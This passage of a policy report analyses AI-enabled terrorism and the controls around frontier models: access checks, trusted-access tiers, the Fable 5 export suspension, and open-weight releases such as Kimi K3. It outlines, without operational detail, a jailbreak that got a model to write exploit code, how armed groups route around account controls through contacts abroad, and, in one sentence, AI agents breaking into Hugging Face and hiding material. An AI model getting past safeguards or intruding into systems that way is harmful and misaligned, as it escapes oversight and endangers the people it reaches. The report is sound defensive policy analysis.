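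The article came out two months before Juelich's study. It cites the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and attributed this to a lack of operational need. Juelich's interviews are strong evidence against that observation, at least for Nigeria. They are much weaker evidence against the article's main claim, because they cannot show how the same fighters would have done without the models.

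Calling the gain "efficiency" can also understate its effect. In the five-step example, nearly twice as many attacks succeed, even though the model introduces no new kind of weapon and every step was already possible without it. The size of the gain is more useful to know, but for most kinds of attack nobody has measured it. According to the article, a systematic review found 28 studies of AI and terrorism, of which only one considered the benefits of easier access to information, and only in passing.

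The evidence so far supports a position between the two camps. Broekaert and Clarke, who warn against alarmism, think that naive optimism about the technology "will not age well" either. The sceptics describe the past better, because chemical and biological attacks have been rare and mostly crude. But that was partly because the work took skill, which the models are beginning to supply.

### Rare catastrophes and frequent attacks

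If models add something to both kinds of attack, developers have to decide how to divide their effort between them. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, writes in the Breaking Defense article that they should consider how likely a threat is as well as how bad it would be.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why people disagree. Suppose conventional terrorism kills 5,000 people a year and models make it 5% deadlier. That is 250 extra deaths a year. Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 100,000, and models triple it. The expected number of extra deaths is:

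(3/1,000 − 1/1,000) × 100,000 = 200 a year

The two figures are almost equal. But the biological figure would be 2,000 if the original chance were 1 in 100, and 20 if it were 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the chance to within a factor of ten, so the calculation can support either side.

The burden that safeguards place on lawful users is easier to compare. Few people have a lawful need for detailed help with a biological weapon, so strictly blocking it inconveniences relatively few. Questions about engines, crowds and routes are almost always innocent, so blocking them would inconvenience many more. This is a good reason to put the strictest safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, even for someone who expects conventional attacks to kill more people.

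Conventional weapons still deserve some attention. Brobst wants developers to hire terrorism specialists and tighten safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. These measures seem sensible, since few civilians need the manual for a heavy machine gun. He also wants companies to help police and intelligence agencies identify suspicious accounts even when no exchange clearly breaks the rules, which would expose many more innocent users to scrutiny.

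The sceptics object to focusing too much on either danger. Governments that devote money and attention to AI-enabled terrorism have less for other counterterrorism work, and Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin think AI in the hands of hostile states and organised criminals may pose a far greater risk. They also warn that repeated talk of a threat can make it seem more plausible than the evidence justifies, as happened before the Iraq war.

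### Predictions that events could test

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026, offers a way to settle some of this. Its authors include Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper. The paper starts from the premise that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened, and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

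Casper explained in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that an attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some frontier AI laws. By comparison, the cases in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker average about two deaths each.

Casper expects the harm to come mainly through biology, chemistry or hacking. If a chatbot helped to design a bomb that killed 60 people, that would be evidence against his view and for Brobst's. It would not contradict the nine predictions, though, because they cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Anyone using the predictions to judge which dangers deserve priority would therefore also need to track large conventional attacks.

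He also told Pazzanese that the model would probably be either an open-weight one or a closed one with poor safeguards. An attack that relied on a well-protected closed model would refute this, as would one that relied on a model stolen before release, unless its weights had already become public. But after an attack, almost anyone would call the safeguards poor, because they had failed. To test the prediction fairly, someone has to rate each model's safeguards before any attack, for example by how many hours experts need to get past them.

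Investigators would also have to establish that AI enabled the attack. Chat records alone are rarely enough to establish whether the attackers would have failed without the model's advice, although a record of repeated failures that ended after a model found the mistake would be strong evidence. Until such an attack happens, no event can confirm a prediction about how the first one will occur, and a year without one would not refute it.

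## Who may use the most capable models, and who checks?

The provider of a closed model can decide whom to serve as well as judge each request. Ordinary accounts get only light checks. Applicants for access to the strongest hacking abilities have to prove who they are, what work they do and how they protect their accounts, and in one programme the US government helps review the applicants.

### Accounts, countries and owners

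Opening an ordinary account usually requires little more than contact details, plus a payment method for a subscription. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company sometimes asks users for a copy of a government-issued identity document and allows no exceptions when it does.

Each company also lists the countries it serves. OpenAI may block or suspend an account used outside the places named in its *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* gives a shorter list. In versions from spring and early summer 2026, neither list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Syria. OpenAI's list includes Afghanistan, Mali, Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan, Yemen, Libya, Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but Anthropic serves none of these. People in many countries with active insurgencies may therefore use ChatGPT but not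 Claude.

These lists are a poor guide to where armed groups can get a model. Both include Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon, the four countries around Lake Chad, so neither would keep out Boko Haram's factions. Anthropic doesn't serve Yemen, but the cell there that wrote missile software used Claude until Anthropic found the accounts and banned them. A company can use a country list to refuse someone, but it still has to work out where that person is.

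In September 2025, Anthropic began refusing companies controlled by owners in places it doesn't serve, wherever the companies themselves operate. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. A Singapore subsidiary with a 60% Chinese parent therefore cannot buy Claude, even though Anthropic serves Singapore. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that Anthropic's leaders wanted to limit military and intelligence use. The rule is aimed at states and their suppliers, and it does little about insurgencies because they have no shareholders.

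Anthropic asks users to verify their identity when they want certain abilities, and sometimes during routine account checks. Under *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the documents. OpenAI runs a similar check on organisations that build on its models. Those it turns down don't gain extra abilities, but they keep the access they already had.

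### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a company relaxes some safeguards for users it has vetted. The table shows the main tiers for cybersecurity, as set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's published rules for its Daybreak programme.

| Tier | Who may apply | Typical permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to intrusions |
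| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Analysing malware, checking that repairs work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised security assessments, research on weaknesses |

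Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which leaves little time to investigate applicants. Decisions on Red Team Access are meant to take two weeks but currently take longer. Red Team applicants must supply evidence that Anthropic can check independently, such as a professional accreditation, and must run background checks on their staff, but Anthropic relies on the organisation's own attestation for several of the security requirements. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. All three tiers prohibit extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic keeps records of members' activity by default to look for misuse.

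OpenAI restricts its newest models more tightly. Blue members get GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as the public version, and only Red members get it with fewer refusals. Red members need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. Individuals who want Blue must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. The key makes an approved account harder to steal, but it is not a check on the owner's intentions.

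Vetting also goes wrong. In guidance current in November 2026, OpenAI apologised for removing some individuals' Blue access after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process. It did not say how many people lost access or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside the company's other safeguards.

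OpenAI grants trusted access for biology only to organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an applicant must prove its identity and show that the research fits its institutional mission. It must also name someone to watch for misuse by its own staff, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These terms fit the danger well, because the person most able to misuse a laboratory's account would be someone who works there. OpenAI said its earlier life sciences programme gave members fuller answers on dual-use subjects while still blocking help with weapons. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and approval for cybersecurity work does not lift its biology safeguards.

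### Release to chosen partners

The strictest option is to give a model only to organisations the developer has picked. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets operators of important systems find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the programme. On 9 June it released the next model to a small number of Glasswing partners as Mythos 5 and to the public, with much stronger safeguards, as Fable 5.

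Anthropic has since loosened the restriction, and within about eight months it went from reserving this class of model for partners it chose to letting individuals apply for it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest version as available to vetted organisations. But every tier of the Cyber Verification Program includes Mythos 5.2, and an independent researcher can apply for the Defense Access tier on an ordinary paid plan. That researcher would get the model with the lowest tier's safeguards, and so still could not do everything a Glasswing partner could.

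Partner-only release gives developers considerable commercial power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools. A security firm that a developer turns away must compete with rivals who have a better model, and it has no regulator to complain to.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

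The order took effect immediately. Anthropic knew roughly where its users were, but had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Many business customers had built Claude into their own products, and Greenberg Traurig warned that automatically passing on a foreign employee's request might also count as an export.

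#### The disputed jailbreak

The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the reason to be a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness.

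Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was no cause for alarm. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses when given the same tasks, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, and barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep the ability from them, since anyone could download Kimi. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the incident in harsher terms, as researchers obtaining information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Both descriptions can be true, since this kind of work is useful for both defence and attack.

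Almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. The government had one good reason to worry even about a minor bypass, because a broad enough one would have given the public the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself thought too dangerous for general release. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and that a rule under which any narrow jailbreak could force a recall would halt new releases across the industry. On the facts made public, Anthropic has the stronger argument. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical evidence.

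Nationality was a strange basis for restricting access. The directive would have cut off a hospital's security team in Canada while letting an American lone attacker, such as the serving soldier behind the Las Vegas bombing, keep his account.

#### The terms of return

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

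Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the model would resist other techniques. The classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests, and after the return some users complained about restrictions on coding and basic biology. According to Anthropic, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

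The company made four commitments:

- to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
- to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share its threat reports before publication;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

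Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria, but it seems to have needed little skill, so it might score high on the third. An agreed scale would not have settled the June dispute by itself, but it would have given both sides the same four criteria to argue about.

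The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The general release followed in July.

### A unit with help from abroad

To see how these controls would affect an armed group, suppose a ten-person unit in a conflict zone consults a closed model every day, using accounts that contacts in another country open and pay for. Boko Haram's AI units had help of this kind.

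| Control | What the provider checks | Likely effect on the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Contact and payment details | Records its use |
| Country list | Where the user appears to be | None in a supported country; elsewhere, slows it |
| Ownership rule | Who controls a business customer | None |
| Identity check | The account holder's document and face | Slows it, and records a real person |
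| Trusted access | Identity, employer, work and security | Stops it in most cases |
| Chosen partners | Everything the developer cares to ask | Stops it, unless a partner's staff help or someone steals access |

Most of the weaker controls examine only the account holder, who may not be the person who reads the answer. An armed group's contact abroad may have a genuine passport, a clean record and a bank card. An identity check would then correctly identify the contact, but the company would learn nothing about the group.

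Even so, the record has some value. A provider that notices alarming questions about explosives can do little more than close the account unless it has checked the user's identity, in which case it can also give the police the name of someone who lives where the police function. The group may find that person harder to replace than an account, particularly if the same person supports several units.

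Bans and identity checks therefore work better together than separately, because quick bans make the group risk exposing its contact more often by opening new verified accounts. As a hypothetical example, if each new account carried a 10% chance of exposure, the chance after seven accounts would be 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. The chance per account would be close to zero if nobody reviewed the conversations.

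Records also have to be kept until somebody needs them. Anthropic requires customers of its Fable and Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days, with some exemptions. That is long enough for a reviewer who spots a pattern within the month, but too short for an investigator who first hears of the unit from a defector a year later.

The unit would probably fail to get trusted access. It would need an employer that can prove its business and, for the higher tiers, a team with a professional history. An existing security firm with a sympathiser on its staff could still pass, which is why OpenAI's biology terms concentrate on insiders. But trusted access restricts only advanced hacking and biology. The units in Nigeria asked about engines, captured weapons, tactics and bombs, and for nearly all of that an ordinary account was enough, without any trusted-access checks.

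### What the companies allow armed forces to do

The companies that ban armed groups from using their models also sell to national militaries. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Governments can also apply to the trusted access programmes. OpenAI has a separate application for them with additional contract terms, and Anthropic lets government teams that test computer defences apply for Red Team Access.

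Anthropic's two prohibitions led to a long dispute with the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's demands.

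President Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that usually applies to suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. They ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts because the government had relied on two legal powers.

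The results conflict. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's written justification as "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. The restriction covers the department and contractors' work for it.

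On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Krumins's summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 20 November, Samuel Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

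The government has not acted as if the models themselves were unsafe. In May its lawyers defended the label in court while officials looked for ways to use Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The National Security Agency, part of the same department, was already using Mythos Preview, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* The department said it worried about depending on a supplier with strong views about military use, which might withdraw its product at a bad moment. An army has reason to worry about that, whether or not the label was justified. But Anthropic relied on the same power to withdraw its product when it banned the cell in Yemen.

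### Where armed forces end and armed groups begin

The companies' rules work best when a user is plainly either a recognised government, which negotiates a contract, or an insurgency, which is banned. State-backed groups fall between the two. A militia may have no contract of its own but receive weapons, money and advice from an army that has one.

If a militia's sponsor is Iran or Russia, neither the state nor the militia may use Claude or ChatGPT, and the company's only problem is detecting them. The militia's access to a model's help is harder to control when the sponsor is a legitimate customer. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to share access with third parties, so a ministry may not lend its account to an allied militia. But an officer could ask a model about a captured weapon and explain the answer to militia members without sharing the account, and the provider would see only an authorised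 user doing military work.

The United States has at times armed and trained non-state forces abroad. If American law permits that support, a contract that allows "any lawful use" of a model, with no other limits, would seem to permit using the model for it. The government's lawyers would decide which armed groups may benefit, and the developer would have given up its say. Anthropic's two prohibitions wouldn't change this much, since neither is about whom the military helps.

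Some armed groups also come to govern. The Taliban fought as an insurgency for twenty years and now govern Afghanistan, where ChatGPT is available and Claude is not. The Houthi movement rules northern Yemen, though most governments don't recognise its rule. In such cases an American company will probably follow US sanctions and terrorist designations. This is practical, but it means that who gets access changes with American foreign policy. A fighter's request can be just as dangerous after his movement takes the capital as it was before.

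### What the checks cost everyone else

Identity checks make users hand over sensitive documents. TechRadar reported that Claude's users worried about this when Anthropic announced its checks in April 2026. Anthropic has promised not to train models on the documents or use them for marketing, and it does not copy them from Persona's systems, but it will disclose them when the law requires it. That is a modest risk for an accountant in Toronto, but someone who documents abuses by a militia or her own government has more to fear from any file that links her face to her account. If she uses Fable, the 30-day retention rule means a company also holds her conversations.

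Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper identity documents, photocopies or digital cards, and these may be all that people displaced by war still have. The rule has a sound purpose, because such documents are easier to forge, but it most affects people in places where identity papers are hardest to replace.

Country lists exclude far more people than they need to. Suppose a country that isn't on the list has a million people who would use a model lawfully and 100 members of armed groups who would misuse it, and that half of those 100 get around the list with help from abroad. The list then stops 50 members of armed groups and a million lawful users, or 20,000 lawful users for each member of an armed group. The numbers are invented, but lawful users would heavily outnumber fighters in any real country. Anthropic's list excludes nurses in Sudan, aid workers in Somalia and local researchers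 who study the conflicts around them. Many of the people it excludes can use ChatGPT instead, but people in Syria cannot, because OpenAI excludes that country too.

Defenders in these countries lose more. A hospital or power company in a war zone is a likely target for hackers, who may be using an open model or stolen access. But Daybreak isn't available in every region, and a small local security firm may lack the certificates and client history that Anthropic wants for Red Team Access. Money is a smaller problem than eligibility. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*), and OpenAI offers subsidised access to nonprofits and infrastructure operators (*Apply for Daybreak access credits*), but neither helps a team that can't get an account.

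These burdens are easier to justify for some controls than for others. Strict vetting, like strict blocking, burdens the fewest people when it applies to advanced hacking and biology, which few people need. Excluding a whole country affects everyone in it, even people with questions about medicine or farming, and barely hinders a group with friends abroad. It would be better to open ordinary service in more of these countries and keep the strict checks for the dangerous abilities, though sanctions law may prevent that in places such as Syria.

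Applicants also need a way to contest a refusal. Anthropic lets people reapply to its cyber programme after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check for Daybreak or explain why it failed, so a legitimate defender who is rejected may never learn what to correct.

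## What changes when a model's weights can be downloaded?

Bans, country lists and identity checks all depend on a provider that controls access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can run it without that provider. The developer then has no account to close, no record of the conversation and no way to recall the copies.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access to the model, so a developer can't apply them to every copy once the weights can be downloaded. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but people who have the weights can often remove it easily. Filtering the training data lasts better because it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a safeguard that can be switched off.

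How much protection remains depends on who runs the copy. Some companies run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access. They could choose to apply most of the controls that providers of closed models use.

| Safeguard | On another company's hosting service | On hardware the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Remains | Remains |
| Refusal training | Remains if the host runs the original version | No guarantee |
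| Classifiers | Only if the host adds them | None |
| Monitoring and bans | Up to the host | None |
| Country lists and identity checks | Up to the host | None |
| Repairs to safeguards | Only if the host installs them | Only if the user wants them |
| Withdrawal | One host can stop, but others can continue | None |

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, its developer can no longer repair every copy. After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every user. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, law-abiding users might have installed the classifier, but an armed group would have kept the old copy.

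### The release of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could hack. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

K3 reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, averaged 11. K3 captured the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven of ten.

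The evaluators also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The evaluators had switched off the American models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores therefore overstate K3's disadvantage for an attacker, since a member of the public would be using the American models with their safeguards on.

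K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A person with a private copy can keep trying without a provider noticing. If the rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), although a real target might notice the failures.

UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run. The assessment covered only hacking, so it does not measure K3's knowledge of chemistry or its usefulness for repairing captured weapons.

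It also went out of date quickly. Moonshot put K3 through much more training and released the result, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. By 5 November the weights were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and that neither completed the institute's hardest network.

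In June, Anthropic had limited access to Mythos 5 to a few partners. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that matched it on those three networks.

### What it takes to run such a model

Moonshot designed K3 to store most of its 2.8 trillion parameters at about four bits, or half a byte, each:

2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Kimi K3's published files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), probably because some parts need more precision. K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", or sub-networks, and uses only 16 of them at a time. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need a different 16. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory has about 2% of what K3 requires.

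One user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running Kimi K3 on 16 of Nvidia's data-centre processors in two machines. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends at least 64 processors to serve the model efficiently. Featherless AI's *How to run Kimi K3 locally* compares the company's hosting service with $740,000 of hardware. Featherless has an interest in making ownership look expensive, but the figure is plausible for machines of this kind.

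Most armed groups could not easily afford such equipment, and running it would also be difficult. Sixteen of these processors, at 700 watts each, draw about 11 kilowatts before cooling. The group would also need an engineer to keep them running and a safe place to put them, which is hard for fighters who have to move. A movement that governs a city is more likely to manage this than one based in the bush.

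#### Hosting services

Hosting removes nearly all of this difficulty. Seven providers were already offering K3 through one marketplace when Willison wrote on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Suppose a unit asks 200 questions a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Its daily bill would be:

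0.4 × $3 + 0.2 × $15 = $4.20

At that rate, $740,000 would pay for more than 480 years of answers. An armed group would have little reason to own the hardware except to keep its questions private.

A hosted model doesn't automatically offer an armed group the privacy of running a model on its own machines. The host takes payment and may keep the conversations, so it could notice the group and close its account. Renting processors offers an intermediate level of privacy. Vast.ai's *Kimi K3* advertises hardware that can run the model on demand. A company that rents out machines usually knows who pays for them but doesn't read what customers do on them. The customer still needs enough skill to set the model up.

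#### Smaller models

A developer can also distil a large model into a smaller one. At four bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes, which many laptops can hold. A model that small would lose much of K3's ability and would probably fail at a 32-step intrusion, but someone who wants a manual translated or an engine fault explained may not notice the difference. Hardware is therefore a bigger barrier to advanced hacking than to the ordinary work that makes up most of what the Boko Haram factions reportedly asked about.

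### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models are often much cheaper than closed ones. AISI estimated that one full run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the others. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep patients' records there. A person documenting a militia's abuses can do the same with her notes if she has a suitable machine, so that no foreign company holds her conversations.

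Users also know that nobody can take the model away. A business running Kimi on its own machines would not have lost access the way Fable 5's users did for 19 days. Some safety research also requires open weights, because researchers have to examine or alter the inside of a model.

Published weights may be the only way for countries without a leading laboratory to run a strong model under their own law. Companies there benefit too. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain should not copy any American ban on Chinese open-weight models, because it would most hurt British firms that can't afford the largest American developers' fees. It cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that some 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Such a ban would also do very little to stop insurgents, who could download the same files elsewhere.

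According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, China supports open release as a hedge against American chip restrictions and a way to spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Whatever China's motives, the models are still useful to government ministries in countries like Ghana and Bangladesh.

Defenders use open models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to decrypt material the agents had hidden and reconstruct what they had done, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". On defence, his argument is supported by the Hugging Face case and by the position of security teams in countries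 where the trusted access programmes don't operate. But one successful investigation can't settle whether defenders gain more than attackers.

### A decision that can't be reversed

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights but can't take them back after publishing them. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the developer is unsure how dangerous the model is, which is usually the case just before release. Testing at that stage also tends to understate the danger, because users keep finding better ways to get results from a model. AISI thinks its own methods probably underestimate open-weight models slightly.

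Supporters of open release can reply that a new model should be judged by what it adds to existing models. Once K3 was public, withholding a slightly weaker model would have protected nobody. That reply is fair for most releases, but it makes the first open release at each new level of ability the important decision. K3.1 Pro was such a release, since no earlier open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks.

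Open-weight models lag several months behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download models with the same ability. The lag helps much less against chemical and biological weapons, because most of the preparations against them take years.

### Tampering tests and data filters

One proposal is for developers to try to remove the safeguards from their own models before publishing them, and to disclose how hard it was and how much of the models' ability survived. This would be cheap compared with training the models, and governments could compare the results. But a safeguard that withstands two weeks of attempts by a company's staff may not withstand a year of attempts by everyone with a copy, and the company can't replace it when it fails. A good result should therefore count for less than it would for a closed model. Until some method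 of safeguarding open models has held up for a long time, it is prudent to judge an open release by what the model could do if it refused nothing.

Filtering addresses that ability directly. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version solved 81% and the original K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. Yet most of the improvement over K3 remained:

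share of the improvement removed = (90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

The cuts probably had so little effect because hacking and programming overlap. Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be excellent at programming, and a model that is good at finding and fixing faults in code has most of the abilities needed to exploit them. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker put off by Moonshot's cuts could have used that model instead.

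Filtering looks more promising for biology, judging by the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, though users can still supply what is missing.

### Staged release

Under staged release, a developer first serves a model from its own computers, where it can watch for misuse, and publishes the weights later. Both Kimi models had a short staged release. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

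K3's eleven-day waiting period was long enough for two governments to run a few hacking tests, but not for a trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks. Moonshot had also promised in its launch announcement, before the evaluators had reported anything, to publish the weights by 27 July. A waiting period protects the public only if a bad result can extend it or cancel the release. Developers have a commercial reason to resist this, since a rival may publish first.

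### Duties on hosting services

Governments could require hosts to check customers' identities, run classifiers and investigate suspicious accounts. For users who can't run the model themselves, this would restore many of the safeguards that publication removes. It would work best for the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run them without a host, but it would not affect the use of a small model on a laptop.

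K3's licence suggests one way to impose such duties. Any business that sells access to hosted models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot wrote this clause to protect its income, but it could also use these agreements to require monitoring. The requirement would not cover smaller hosts, and it would not stop anyone willing to ignore the licence.

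Hosts compete on price and privacy, and checking customers raises prices and reduces privacy. If six of the seven early K3 providers monitored their customers carefully, an armed group would look for the seventh. Rules in one country could also push such customers to hosts in another. Requiring hosts to check customers would still make misuse harder for people without technical skill, and it would create records that often don't exist now. Applying the strictest checks only to hosts of the most capable models would spare small firms that host less capable ones.

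### China's draft export controls

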